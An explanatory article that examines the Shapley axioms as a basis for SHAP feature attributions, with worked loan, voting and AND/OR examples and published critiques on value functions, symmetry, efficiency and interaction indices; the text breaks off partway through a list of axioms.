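# Critiques of the Shapley axioms as a foundation for feature attribution

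## The Shapley value and its use in explaining predictions

A feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a number for its part in the prediction. If a model scores a loan application, the features might be the applicant's income, debts and years in work, and the attribution shows how much of the score is assigned to each. Many attribution tools rely on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The best known of these tools is a software package called SHAP. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds.

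People usually defend these tools by citing Shapley's proof that only one rule satisfies a short list of axioms, which look like reasonable conditions of fairness. Critics accept the theorem but dispute its relevance to explanations. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025), for example, calls the relevance of such axioms to feature attribution debatable. To judge this dispute, readers need to know fairly exactly what the rule computes and what the axioms require.

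### Games and marginal contributions

A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players and a value function v, also called the characteristic function, which assigns a number to every subset of the players. Game theorists call these subsets coalitions and interpret v(S) as the amount that the members of S could secure together without outside help.

A prediction can be treated as a game in which the features are the players and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. Suppose a model uses income and debt to give loan applicants an approval score between 0 and 1, and one applicant scores 0.9. The expected score is 0.4 when neither feature is known, 0.6 when only this applicant's income is known, and 0.5 when only the debt is known. The attributions to income and debt must add up to 0.5, the difference between the applicant's score and the average of 0.4.

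The marginal contribution of a player to a coalition is the change in v when that player joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Income contributes 0.2 if it comes first (from 0.4 to 0.6) and 0.4 if it comes after debt (from 0.5 to 0.9). Debt contributes 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after income. Neither feature has a single obvious contribution, because each adds more when the other is already present. The Shapley value averages a player's marginal contributions over every order in which the players can join. With two orders, income gets (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 and debt gets (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. A score can also be negative, if learning the feature's value lowers the expected output on average.

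With n players there are n! orders, and many of them place the same players ahead of player i. Grouping those orders together gives the usual formula for the Shapley value φ(i):

φ(i) = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Each coalition size from 0 to n − 1 has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. In a model with ten features, a feature's contribution to the empty coalition therefore has as much weight as its contributions to all 126 coalitions of four other features combined.

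The choice of weights makes a difference once there are three players. *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) compares the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, a rule from the study of voting that weights all coalitions equally. In the test game, each of three players earns nothing alone, the three pairs earn 7, 6 and 5, and all three players together earn 10. The Banzhaf value gives them 4.5, 4 and 3.5, for a total of 12, which is 2 more than they have to share. The Shapley value gives them 23/6, 20/6 and 17/6, which add up to 10.

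### The four axioms

Both rules are averages of marginal contributions and both look sensible, so a preference for one needs a reason. Shapley's approach was to write down the properties that a rule for sharing ought to have, and then to find out which rules have them. In the form now common in machine learning, there are four:

- Efficiency: the scores of all the players sum to v(all) − v(none).
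- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j get equal scores.
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then i gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, a·v + b·w, then each player's score in it is a times the player's score in v plus b times the player's score in w.

Machine-learning papers often call the efficiency axiom "completeness" or "local accuracy", and the dummy axiom "null player" or "missingness". Additivity is the special case of linearity in which both weights are 1.

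*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes a 100-seat parliament that illustrates the second and third axioms. Two parties hold 46 seats each, a third holds 5, and three more hold one each. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority of at least 51 votes and 0 otherwise. The one-seat parties never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so by the dummy axiom they get nothing. Any two of the other three parties make a majority, so the party with 5 seats is interchangeable with the parties that have 46, and by symmetry and efficiency each of the three gets a third. The number of seats affects the result only through v. Likewise, knowledge about a feature beyond its effect on v has no influence on its score.

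*The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) illustrates linearity with a cricket match in which the toss matters. Let v be the game that the players face if their team wins the toss, and w the game if it loses. Under linearity, a player's expected share before the toss is the average of the player's shares in v and w, weighted by the chances of winning and losing the toss. The counterpart in machine learning is a model that averages the outputs of two others. If the value of a set of features is defined as an average model output, the game for the combined model is the average of the two separate games, so each feature's score is the average of its two separate scores.

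Sources list the axioms differently, but all the lists described here single out the same rule. Narahari gives three axioms, as Shapley did, because one of them covers both efficiency and dummy. It requires the members of any "carrier", a coalition that contains every player with any influence on v, to divide the whole gain among themselves. Adding a player without influence to a carrier produces another carrier with the same amount to share, so that player must get zero. Endriss states dummy more broadly, requiring that a player i who adds v({i}) to every coalition gets that amount. Some authors also state symmetry as a condition on names, under which relabelling the players must only relabel the scores.

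### Dividends, and why only one rule is left

A second way to compute the Shapley value, which also explains the theorem, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1963 he split the value function v into what game theorists now call Harsanyi dividends. A coalition's dividend is the value it creates beyond what its smaller subsets already create.

In the loan example, the starting point is 0.4. Income by itself adds 0.2, which is its dividend, and debt by itself adds 0.1. If nothing else were going on, knowing both would bring the expected score to 0.7. The model's score is 0.9, so the pair has a joint dividend of 0.2 that belongs to neither feature alone. Splitting it equally gives income 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and debt 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, as before. In general, with d(S) for the dividend of S:

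d(S) = v(S) − the sum of the dividends of all smaller subsets of S, including the empty one

φ(i) = sum, over all coalitions S that contain i, of d(S) / |S|

Dividends can be negative. In Endriss's game the pairs have dividends of 7, 6 and 5, which add up to 18, but the three players together earn only 10. The full group's dividend is 10 − 18 = −8, and each player is assigned a third of it. The first player is in the pairs with dividends of 7 and 6, so it gets 7/2 + 6/2 − 8/3 = 23/6, which matches the average over orders. In an explanation, a negative dividend can arise when two features carry much the same information, so that the second adds little once the first is known.

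The theorem's proof starts with unanimity games. For any coalition T, the unanimity game on T gives 1 to every coalition that includes all of T and 0 to every other, much like a contract that needs the signature of everyone in T. When this game is multiplied by a number c, the axioms determine every player's score. A player outside T never changes a coalition's value, so it gets zero by the dummy axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry. The scores sum to c by efficiency, so each member of T must get c / |T|.

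Every other game is a sum of unanimity games, once one subtracts v(none) so that the empty coalition is worth zero. The multipliers are exactly the dividends. For the loan applicant the sum has three terms:

| Features known | Average score | Gain over 0.4 | Income game (c = 0.2) | Debt game (c = 0.1) | Joint game (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
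| Debt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In each row the last three columns add up to the gain. With three features there would be seven unanimity games, and with n features 2ⁿ − 1. Narahari proves that no unanimity game is a linear combination of the others, so each game can be split into multiples of unanimity games in only one way. Endriss finds the multipliers for single players first, then for larger and larger coalitions.

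The first three axioms determine the scores only for unanimity games. Linearity extends them to all other games by requiring the scores in a sum of games to be the sums of the scores in each game. Anyone who accepts the four axioms must therefore give income 0.2 + 0.1 and debt 0.1 + 0.1. Since dividends can be negative, the argument also needs the axioms to hold for games with negative values, so Endriss drops the usual restriction to non-negative games before starting the proof.

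This shows that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. It is easier to check that the average over orders satisfies them. In any single order, the marginal contributions add up to v(all) − v(none), because each player's contribution is measured from the value reached by the players before. A player who never changes v contributes zero in every order. Two interchangeable players swap contributions when they swap places, so their averages are equal. The average is linear in v, so its value for a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of its values for each game. Serrano finds it especially surprising that the axioms lead to marginal contributions, since none of them, except perhaps dummy, suggests the idea.

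The Shapley value divides each coalition's dividend equally among its members. Il Idrissi and colleagues discuss a larger family of rules, the Harsanyi set, which also allows other fixed proportions. One such rule would give the whole joint dividend of 0.2 to income, resulting in attributions of 0.4 and 0.1. Like the Shapley value, that rule satisfies efficiency, dummy and linearity, but it violates symmetry.

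### From game theory to SHAP

Shapley developed the value during his doctoral research at Princeton to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. Statisticians later arrived at much the same averaging when they tried to measure how much each predictor matters in a linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of several variables. A common measure is R², the proportion of the outcome's variance that the regression accounts for. When predictors are correlated, the amount each one adds to R² depends on which others are already in the regression.

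In a textbook of the early 1980s, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging these additions over all orders. The result is the Shapley value of a game in which v(S) is the R² of a regression on the predictors in S, though they did not use that name. In 1987 the statistician William Kruskal made a similar proposal for predictors that have no natural order. He measured each predictor by the share of the remaining unexplained variance that it explains when it enters, so his scores are similar to Shapley values of R² but need not equal them. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) explicitly used the Shapley value from game theory and recommended it for regressions with strongly correlated predictors, where the ordinary coefficients can mislead. Grömping points out in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*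 that this was an existing measure under a new description. Stufken had noted the link to Shapley in 1992.

These regression scores describe a model's fit to a whole dataset. In papers from 2010 and 2014, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions, so that the game depends on the particular case and v(all) is the model's output for it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented SHAP in 2017, with their own uniqueness claim for a class of explanations that includes several earlier methods. These explanations are additive, meaning that a base value plus the feature scores equals the prediction. For the loan applicant, 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) described the Shapley value as emerging as "the de facto approach to feature attribution" and credited its axiomatic guarantees.

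Lundberg and Lee also made the scores practical to compute. An exact calculation requires a value for every coalition, and with 30 features there are more than a billion coalitions. The SHAP software therefore includes KernelSHAP, which estimates the scores for any model from a sample of coalitions, and TreeSHAP, a faster method for models built from decision trees. From here on, "SHAP score" means the exact Shapley value of a feature in a game built from a model's expected output. The software usually estimates this value.

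One part of the construction is still open. "The model's average output when one knows only some features" could mean two things, depending on how one fills in the others. An interventional value function holds the known features at the applicant's values and draws the unknown ones from the data without regard to the known ones. A conditional value function draws the unknown features from cases that share the applicant's known values. In symbols, with f for the model, x for the applicant's values and X for a random case:

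interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X), given that X equals x on S ]

If only the applicant's income is known, the interventional average uses the debts of all applicants, while the conditional average uses only the debts of applicants with the same income. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree when the features are statistically independent and otherwise lead to different Shapley values. Each set of scores satisfies all four axioms in its own game, since the axioms apply only after someone has chosen v. The name SHAP is used for both. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with the conditional function, but KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent and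 so in effect approximates the interventional one.

The method has since spread well beyond the research groups that developed it. Il Idrissi and colleagues call cooperative game theory a cornerstone of methods for interpreting models after training, largely because of Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey call feature attribution in general one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) regard SHAP scores as flawed and propose a replacement, but they also call SHAP the best-known feature attribution method and describe its uses in machine learning as ubiquitous.

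## What the uniqueness theorem proves about explanations

Defenders of SHAP usually argue from uniqueness. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

- An explanation of a prediction is a list of numbers, one for each feature.
- A game v represents the prediction to be explained.
- The four axioms are requirements that a good explanation should meet.
- Only the Shapley value meets them.
- So the Shapley value of v is the right explanation.

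Most machine-learning researchers know the argument in the form Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) used it to choose a method for models built from decision trees. They called uniqueness "strong motivation to use SHAP values" and pointed out that the only earlier method for explaining single predictions of such models lacks one of the required properties. But Shapley's theorem establishes only that no other rule meets the axioms, so the rest of the argument needs separate support.

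Using one number per feature comes from a definition. Lundberg and Lee first describe an explanation broadly, as any interpretable approximation of the original model, but then consider only additive ones, like the loan applicant's 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2. That explanation gives the correct output when both features are known and when neither is. With only income known, it gives 0.7 instead of the model's average of 0.6, and with only debt known, it gives 0.6 instead of 0.5. No additive explanation can match all four values, because income and debt together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects.

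The theorem only compares additive explanations with one another, so it doesn't show whether another kind of explanation would be better. Sarpong and Commey treat attribution as one narrow problem within explanation, which also includes rules, comparable examples and descriptions of what would have changed the outcome.

### From a model to a game

Shapley's theorem determines how to compute the scores from v, but whoever sets up the game chooses how to construct v from the model. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this in passing by stating their result "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given way of representing missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi make it their main objection in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020). They list several methods that apply the Shapley value to the same problem through different games, and conclude that the differences in the results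 make the uniqueness claim "meaningless".

An example from Merrick and Taly gives an idea of the size of these differences. A moving company's model gives a job applicant a score of 1 if the applicant is male and a good lifter, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The task is to explain the score of a man who lifts well. Four published methods fill in the unknown features in four different ways:

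| Source of the unknown features | v(none) | v(sex) | v(lifting) | Score for sex | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who share the known values | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| All applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All applicants, each feature drawn separately | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All possible values, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

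In every game, v is 1 when both features are known, and every pair of scores is an exact Shapley value and satisfies all four axioms. But the score for lifting is 17 times the score for sex in the top row, while the two scores are equal in the bottom row.

Sundararajan and Najmi trace the problem to a confusion between two functions. Each axiom has the form "if the function has this property, the scores must have that one". People naturally take "the function" to be the model f, but the axioms apply to v, which usually depends on the data as well. A property of f need not carry over to v, so a feature the model never uses can still receive a nonzero score. The axioms still hold for v, but Sundararajan and Najmi see no natural interpretation of them there.

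Sundararajan and Najmi also describe an extreme case. Suppose v is conditional and estimated from the training data, and we want to explain the model's prediction for one patient. If the measurements are precise, this patient may be the only one with exactly that blood pressure, the only one with exactly that body mass index, and so on, so that any single feature identifies the patient. The first feature in each order then gets the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and the others get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of how the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi say that a tiny amount of noise in the data would have this effect on their own test model, a linear predictor of diabetes progression. Counting nearby values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how near the values must be, which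 the theorem doesn't specify.

The scores also depend on the choice of players. Kumar and colleagues consider the case where one feature duplicates another. Suppose that the loan data record the applicant's debt twice, in two currencies, and that v is conditional. The second record adds no information and the predictions stay the same, but the 0.5 is now divided among three players instead of two. Income now comes before any record of debt in only a third of the orders, down from half. Its score therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.33. The two debt records get 0.083 each, so the total for debt falls from 0.2 to 0.17.

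Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem about f directly, for a method they call Baseline Shapley, which takes the values of unknown features from a single reference case, the baseline. If features can vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms restated for f, so uniqueness requires two more conditions. The first is that a feature's score must not depend on its units, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The second is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value must not lower its score.

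A different extra condition leads to a different method. If the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, one might want the scores to be proportional to the inputs. When this condition replaces the one about rising features, the only method that satisfies all the conditions is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from the baseline to the case. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs 5 and 1, Baseline Shapley gives scores of 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Both pairs add up to 216. Anyone who calls one of them the right explanation has to defend both the extra condition and the baseline.

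### Symmetry is not redundant

Lundberg and Lee started from H. P. Young's 1985 theorem rather than Shapley's own axioms. Young's theorem shows that efficiency, symmetry and a condition on marginal contributions single out the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee's version has three properties: local accuracy (efficiency), missingness and consistency. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input, which is narrower than the dummy axiom. Consistency requires that if the model changes and a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its score must not fall. They stated that these three properties are enough to single out the Shapley value, and that Young's symmetry condition is redundant in this setting.

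Sundararajan and Najmi showed that this is wrong. Their counterexample is a model that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1 in the case being explained. The inputs are independent, and each is 0 in nearly all other cases. The expected output therefore stays close to 0 until all three are known, and then becomes 1. The Shapley value gives each input about a third.

A rule could instead use a single joining order, x₁, then x₂, then x₃, and give each input its marginal contribution in that order. Nearly all of the output would then go to x₃. This rule satisfies every axiom except symmetry. It is locally accurate because the contributions along any one order add up to the total. It satisfies missingness because an absent input changes nothing when it joins. It is consistent because each score is a single marginal contribution, which cannot fall if none of that input's marginal contributions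 falls.

The fixed order satisfies both local accuracy and consistency, which contradicts Lundberg and Lee's inference from their theorem that any method not based on Shapley values must violate at least one of them. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), also gives a counterexample and the full proof that the 2017 paper lacks, with symmetry restored as a fourth property. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey still repeat the uncorrected version.

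The mistake is easy to repair mathematically, but it matters more for the argument from uniqueness. Consistency is an appealing condition on explanations, and it seemed to imply symmetry. Because it doesn't, a defender of SHAP has to argue separately that features with equal contributions should get equal scores.

Sundararajan and Najmi use the same product to criticise Deep SHAP, a faster method from the 2017 paper that applies the Shapley value to a neural network layer by layer. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then the result by x₃, Deep SHAP gives half of the output to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If the network starts with x₂ and x₃ instead, x₁ gets half, even though the two networks compute the same function. Each layer's scores satisfy the axioms, but the combined scores break symmetry.

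### Fairness among features

Writers on the Shapley value often call its axioms fair. The word has a clear meaning for business partners, who have put in work, want a return on it, and can complain or leave if their share is too small.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, discuss balanced contributions, a condition that can replace dummy, symmetry and linearity in the theorem. It requires any two players to gain equally from each other's presence. Suppose that in a loan model, income scores 0.2 without debt in the game and 0.3 with it, while debt scores 0.1 without income and 0.2 with it. Each gains 0.1 from the other's presence, which two partners could accept as fair.

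Income and debt have no interests and made no agreement, so an uneven split between them harms neither. The people with something at stake are the applicant, the bank and anyone who has to check the model. An even split among features does not ensure that any of these people are treated fairly, and a model that discriminates against some applicants can still have "fair" SHAP scores. The axioms therefore need a different justification, based on what they allow a reader to learn from the scores.

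Sundararajan and Najmi offer a short reason for each axiom. They regard efficiency as part of the framing of the problem, since the aim is to apportion the whole difference between the output and a reference. They justify linearity by arguing that attributions force a model into a linear form, and so ought to preserve any linear structure it already has. They find it natural to give a score of zero to features that the model ignores, and they write that symmetry has an "obvious justification". None of these reasons appeals to fairness. They are sensible but much weaker than a proof, and the conclusion that SHAP scores are the right explanation can be no stronger than these reasons.

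Fryer and colleagues warn of an over-reliance on axiomatic "guarantees", which they have seen in both universities and industry. They think that simple and intuitive axioms encourage people to see the Shapley value as an interpretable measure of importance, even though the exact meaning of importance must still be established for each use. They study feature selection, but they conclude that in every machine learning task, the relevance of the Shapley value depends on the particular game and takes real work to justify from the axioms.

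### Explanations as contrasts

One way to give the scores a clear meaning is to read them as contrastive explanations, that is, explanations of why one thing happened rather than another. Kumar and colleagues and Merrick and Taly both draw on social science research finding that people explain events this way, especially surprising ones. On this reading, SHAP scores explain why the model gave this output rather than the average one.

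Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no case with the average output. The moving company's model, for example, has an average score of 0.5, but every applicant gets either 0 or 1. The question "why 1 rather than 0.5?" therefore compares the applicant with one who doesn't exist, and a person who understood the model would never expect a score of 0.5.

Merrick and Taly propose choosing the comparison deliberately. They define a game for each reference case, in which unknown features take that case's values, and prove from linearity that the scores relative to a group are the average of the scores relative to its members. One of their models, which predicts whether a borrower will default, gives a rejected applicant a risk of 0.28. The average risk is 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted applicants. Compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts adds 0.10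 to the risk, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each add 0.00 after rounding. Compared with accepted applicants, those last three features add 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. The second set of scores would probably be more useful to someone who wants to know why the bank rejected this applicant.

Averaging over references can also hide large scores. Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction of 210 hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day gets an average score of only 3, because its positive and negative scores nearly cancel out. Yet in more than 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases, the hour has the largest score of any feature in absolute value.

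This reading does not cover conditional value functions, which cannot be broken down into comparisons with single cases in the same way. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that an average over many contrasts makes a good summary, because people are selective about which contrasts they consider. In their example, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. If it has both mutations, neither was necessary but the temperature was, so people prefer to cite the temperature. If a coalition of these factors is worth 1 when it is enough to produce long wings and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. The mutations therefore get a third of the credit, even though the beetle would have grown long wings with only one of them.

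The contrastive reading makes the choice of v easier to defend, since a specific question can justify a specific reference group. It also makes the uniqueness claim more modest, because the attribution is unique only relative to that question. Merrick and Taly themselves conclude that axiomatic guarantees "do not inherently guarantee relevant explanations".

### What the axioms are good for

The axioms are still useful, and Sarpong and Commey give the best recent case for them. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for every dataset, while a good benchmark result may not hold beyond the datasets tested. Axioms also help when two methods disagree about a prediction. There is often no answer to which is correct, but one can check which axioms each method satisfies and decide which axioms matter for the purpose at hand.

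Because SHAP rests on stated axioms, a critic can say exactly which one is mistaken. Rival methods often guarantee fewer such properties. Sarpong and Commey collect 17 axioms from several lines of research and check more than 20 methods against nine properties. The exact Shapley value satisfies eight of the nine without conditions. Guided backpropagation, which traces an image model's output back to the pixels by modified rules, satisfies none without conditions. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs around a case, is guaranteed to satisfy efficiency only if it uses the sample weights that reproduce the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee had already objected that LIME's usual weights are chosen by rough judgement.

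Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It covers the model output being explained, the definition of a feature, the reference data, the value function, the sampling of coalitions, the axioms satisfied and not satisfied, the approximation error, the results of basic sanity checks, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failures that might apply. In their example report for a credit-risk model, they specify an interventional value function with 1,000 reference cases and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. By their standard, a study that gives a feature's Shapley value without stating the value function reports an "underdetermined" quantity.

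The checklist would expose most of the choices that the argument from uniqueness leaves out, but it doesn't determine which choices to make. It is a proposal by two researchers, not an agreed standard. Sarpong and Commey say it is an open problem which axioms people endorse for an explanation, and whether explanations that satisfy those axioms are more useful.

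## Efficiency: whether scores should add up to the prediction

For a single prediction, efficiency requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. This requirement makes sense for business partners sharing profits. If three partners earn 10, a rule that assigns them 9 in total leaves 1 undistributed, and a rule that assigns them 12, as the Banzhaf value does in Endriss's game, promises more than the firm can pay.

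Crediting one feature with an effect does not leave less credit for the others. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and low debts. The bank would have refused an approved applicant who lacked either one, so each feature made the whole difference between approval and refusal. The two effects add up to twice that difference, without contradiction.

A defender of efficiency therefore needs another argument, and the best one is about completeness. If the scores must sum to a known total, a reader who sees only the five largest can work out how much of the prediction is left to the other features. But efficiency may conflict with other properties. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements all at once.

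Requiring feature scores to add up to the prediction combines two separate demands: that the numbers in an explanation should sum to the output, and that each number should belong to a single feature, so that any joint effect has to be divided among the features that produce it. In the loan example, an explanation could instead list the three dividends: 0.2 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0.2 for the pair. These have the required sum but leave the joint effect undivided. The completeness argument supports this list just as strongly as it supports the Shapley scores.

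### One half each for AND and OR

The effect of dividing the whole prediction among single features is easiest to see in models with two features, each either 0 or 1. The baseline is (0, 0), the input to explain is (1, 1), and an unknown feature takes its baseline value. The model "x₁ AND x₂" outputs 1 only if both features are 1, "x₁ OR x₂" outputs 1 if at least one is, and a third model averages the two features.

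| Model | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the AND model, a feature contributes 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. In the OR model, it is the other way round, and in the averaging model a feature always contributes 1/2. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 1/2 in all three models.

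Changing just one feature to 0 flips the output of AND, halves the output of the averaging model, and leaves the output of OR at 1, because the other feature is enough to keep it there. The scores don't reflect these differences, so someone who wants to know what would have reversed the decision cannot learn it from them.

The two features are interchangeable in each model, so symmetry makes their scores equal, and efficiency makes them sum to 1. Any rule that satisfies both axioms must therefore give each feature one half, so the result doesn't depend on the particular weights in the Shapley formula. Dropping efficiency helps only if the replacement rule gives the models different scores. If a feature's score is the amount the output falls when that feature alone changes, both features score 1 in AND and 0 in OR. The Banzhaf value also violates efficiency in general, but it still gives each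 feature one half in all three models.

Dividing the joint effect in a more sophisticated way doesn't help either. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) describes an equal split as less informative, and instead breaks each feature's change into small steps that act as separate players. The shares then depend on how the joint effect builds up as the features change. This can separate two features with different roles, but not x₁ and x₂, which have the same role in AND and the same role in OR.

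Dividing joint effects can also give a score of 0 to a feature that affects the prediction. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, construct an admissions model with output g + d − 2gd. Gender g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, the department d is 1 or −1, and the model admits applicants whose output is above 0. Both features average 0. A woman who applies to department 1 has an output of 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there has an output of 2 and is admitted. Yet her gender's score is 0, because adding it before the department raises the output by 1 and adding it after the department lowers the output by 1. The department's score is 0 for the same reason. These scores satisfy efficiency because her output equals the average output.

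In the beetle example, long wings require the right temperature and at least one of two mutations. It illustrates the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that people prefer necessary causes to merely sufficient ones. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues called this preference "fundamentally at odds" with dividing the prediction additively among the three causes.

This complaint is too strong if it is about ranking, because the temperature's score of 2/3 is four times that of either mutation. The problem is that causes with different effects can get the same score. The temperature has a joint dividend of 1 with each mutation, and all three causes together have a dividend of −1, because the second mutation adds nothing once the first is there. Each mutation therefore gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A cause that always added 1/6 by itself would also get 1/6, but removing it would shorten the wings a little, while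 removing one mutation would change nothing.

### Measuring what single scores leave out

One response is to keep the scores and attach a warning where they lose a lot of information. *Shapley Residuals* provides a measure of that loss. We can picture the coalitions as corners of a cube (a square, if there are two features), with an edge between any two coalitions that differ by one feature. Each edge is labeled with the marginal contribution of the feature that joins along it. To find the residual of x₁, we keep the numbers on the edges where x₁ joins and replace all the others with 0. We then look for a game whose marginal contributions match the numbers on every edge.

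If x₁ adds the same amount to every coalition, some game matches its contributions exactly. Otherwise, the closest game is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst proved that in this game, the value of all features minus the value of none equals the Shapley value of x₁. The remaining errors on the edges form the residual.

For AND, the edges where x₁ joins have the numbers 0 and 1. The closest game gives 1/4 to x₁ alone, −1/4 to x₂ alone and 1/2 to both, so it misses the target by 1/4 on each of the four edges. For OR, the errors have the same size and opposite signs, and for the averaging model they are all 0. The length of the residual, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, is 1/2 for both AND and OR. This nonzero length correctly shows that neither model simply adds its features, but it does not distinguish between them.

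With three features, residuals can also help locate an interaction. Take the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features that average 0. At (1, 1, 1), both models output 3 and every feature scores 1. In the second model, however, raising x₂ by one unit changes the output twice as much as raising x₁ by one unit. The residual in that model is 0 for x₁ and nonzero for x₂ and x₃. The residual for a set of features is the sum of their individual residuals. For x₂ and x₃ this sum is 0, which means that they interact only with each other.

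Kumar and colleagues found a realistic case in a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. The average predicted probability is 0.24. It rises to 0.40 when only the light level, 320, is known, and to 0.25 when only the hour, 10, is known. When both are known, it falls to 0.01. Light therefore contributes 0.16 if it comes first and −0.24 if it comes second, which average to a score of −0.04. Light's large residual shows that two sizeable effects have nearly cancelled out, but a reader who saw only the score would think light was almost irrelevant.

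The paper that introduced residuals presents them as a warning, not an explanation, and leaves open whether people can use them to make better decisions. A large residual can have different causes. Under a conditional value function, correlated features produce residuals even if the model only adds them up. For the model x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), with a correlation of 0.5, the scores are 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 1 and 3, and both residuals have length 1. Computing residuals also requires the value of every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features.

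### Scoring groups as well as features

The main reply to the AND/OR problem is to give scores to groups of features too. This keeps the demand for a correct sum and gives up the demand that every number belong to a single feature. Most methods start from a measure of how much two features i and j add together, beyond their separate contributions, when a coalition T is already present:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

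The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens axiomatized in 1999, averages this quantity over all coalitions T. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a positive average indicates the features complement each other and a negative one indicates they are redundant. The index keeps the ordinary Shapley values as the scores of single features. Those already sum to the whole output, so adding the scores of pairs and larger groups usually makes the total differ from the output.

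*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows why it is useful for scores to add up to the prediction when groups of features are scored too. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, with features that are 0 or 1, the Shapley interaction index gives c/2 to each pair, or 1.5c in total, although one would expect each feature to get 1 and the three pairs to share c. For a majority vote among three players, it gives 0 to every pair and −2 to the group of three. As the number of voters grows, the sum of the interaction scores grows in size without limit and keeps switching sign, even though the total to be explained is only 1.

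Their own index has an order k, the size of the largest group that gets a score. It is the only index that satisfies these five axioms:

- Linearity: as for single features, but applied to the scores of groups too.
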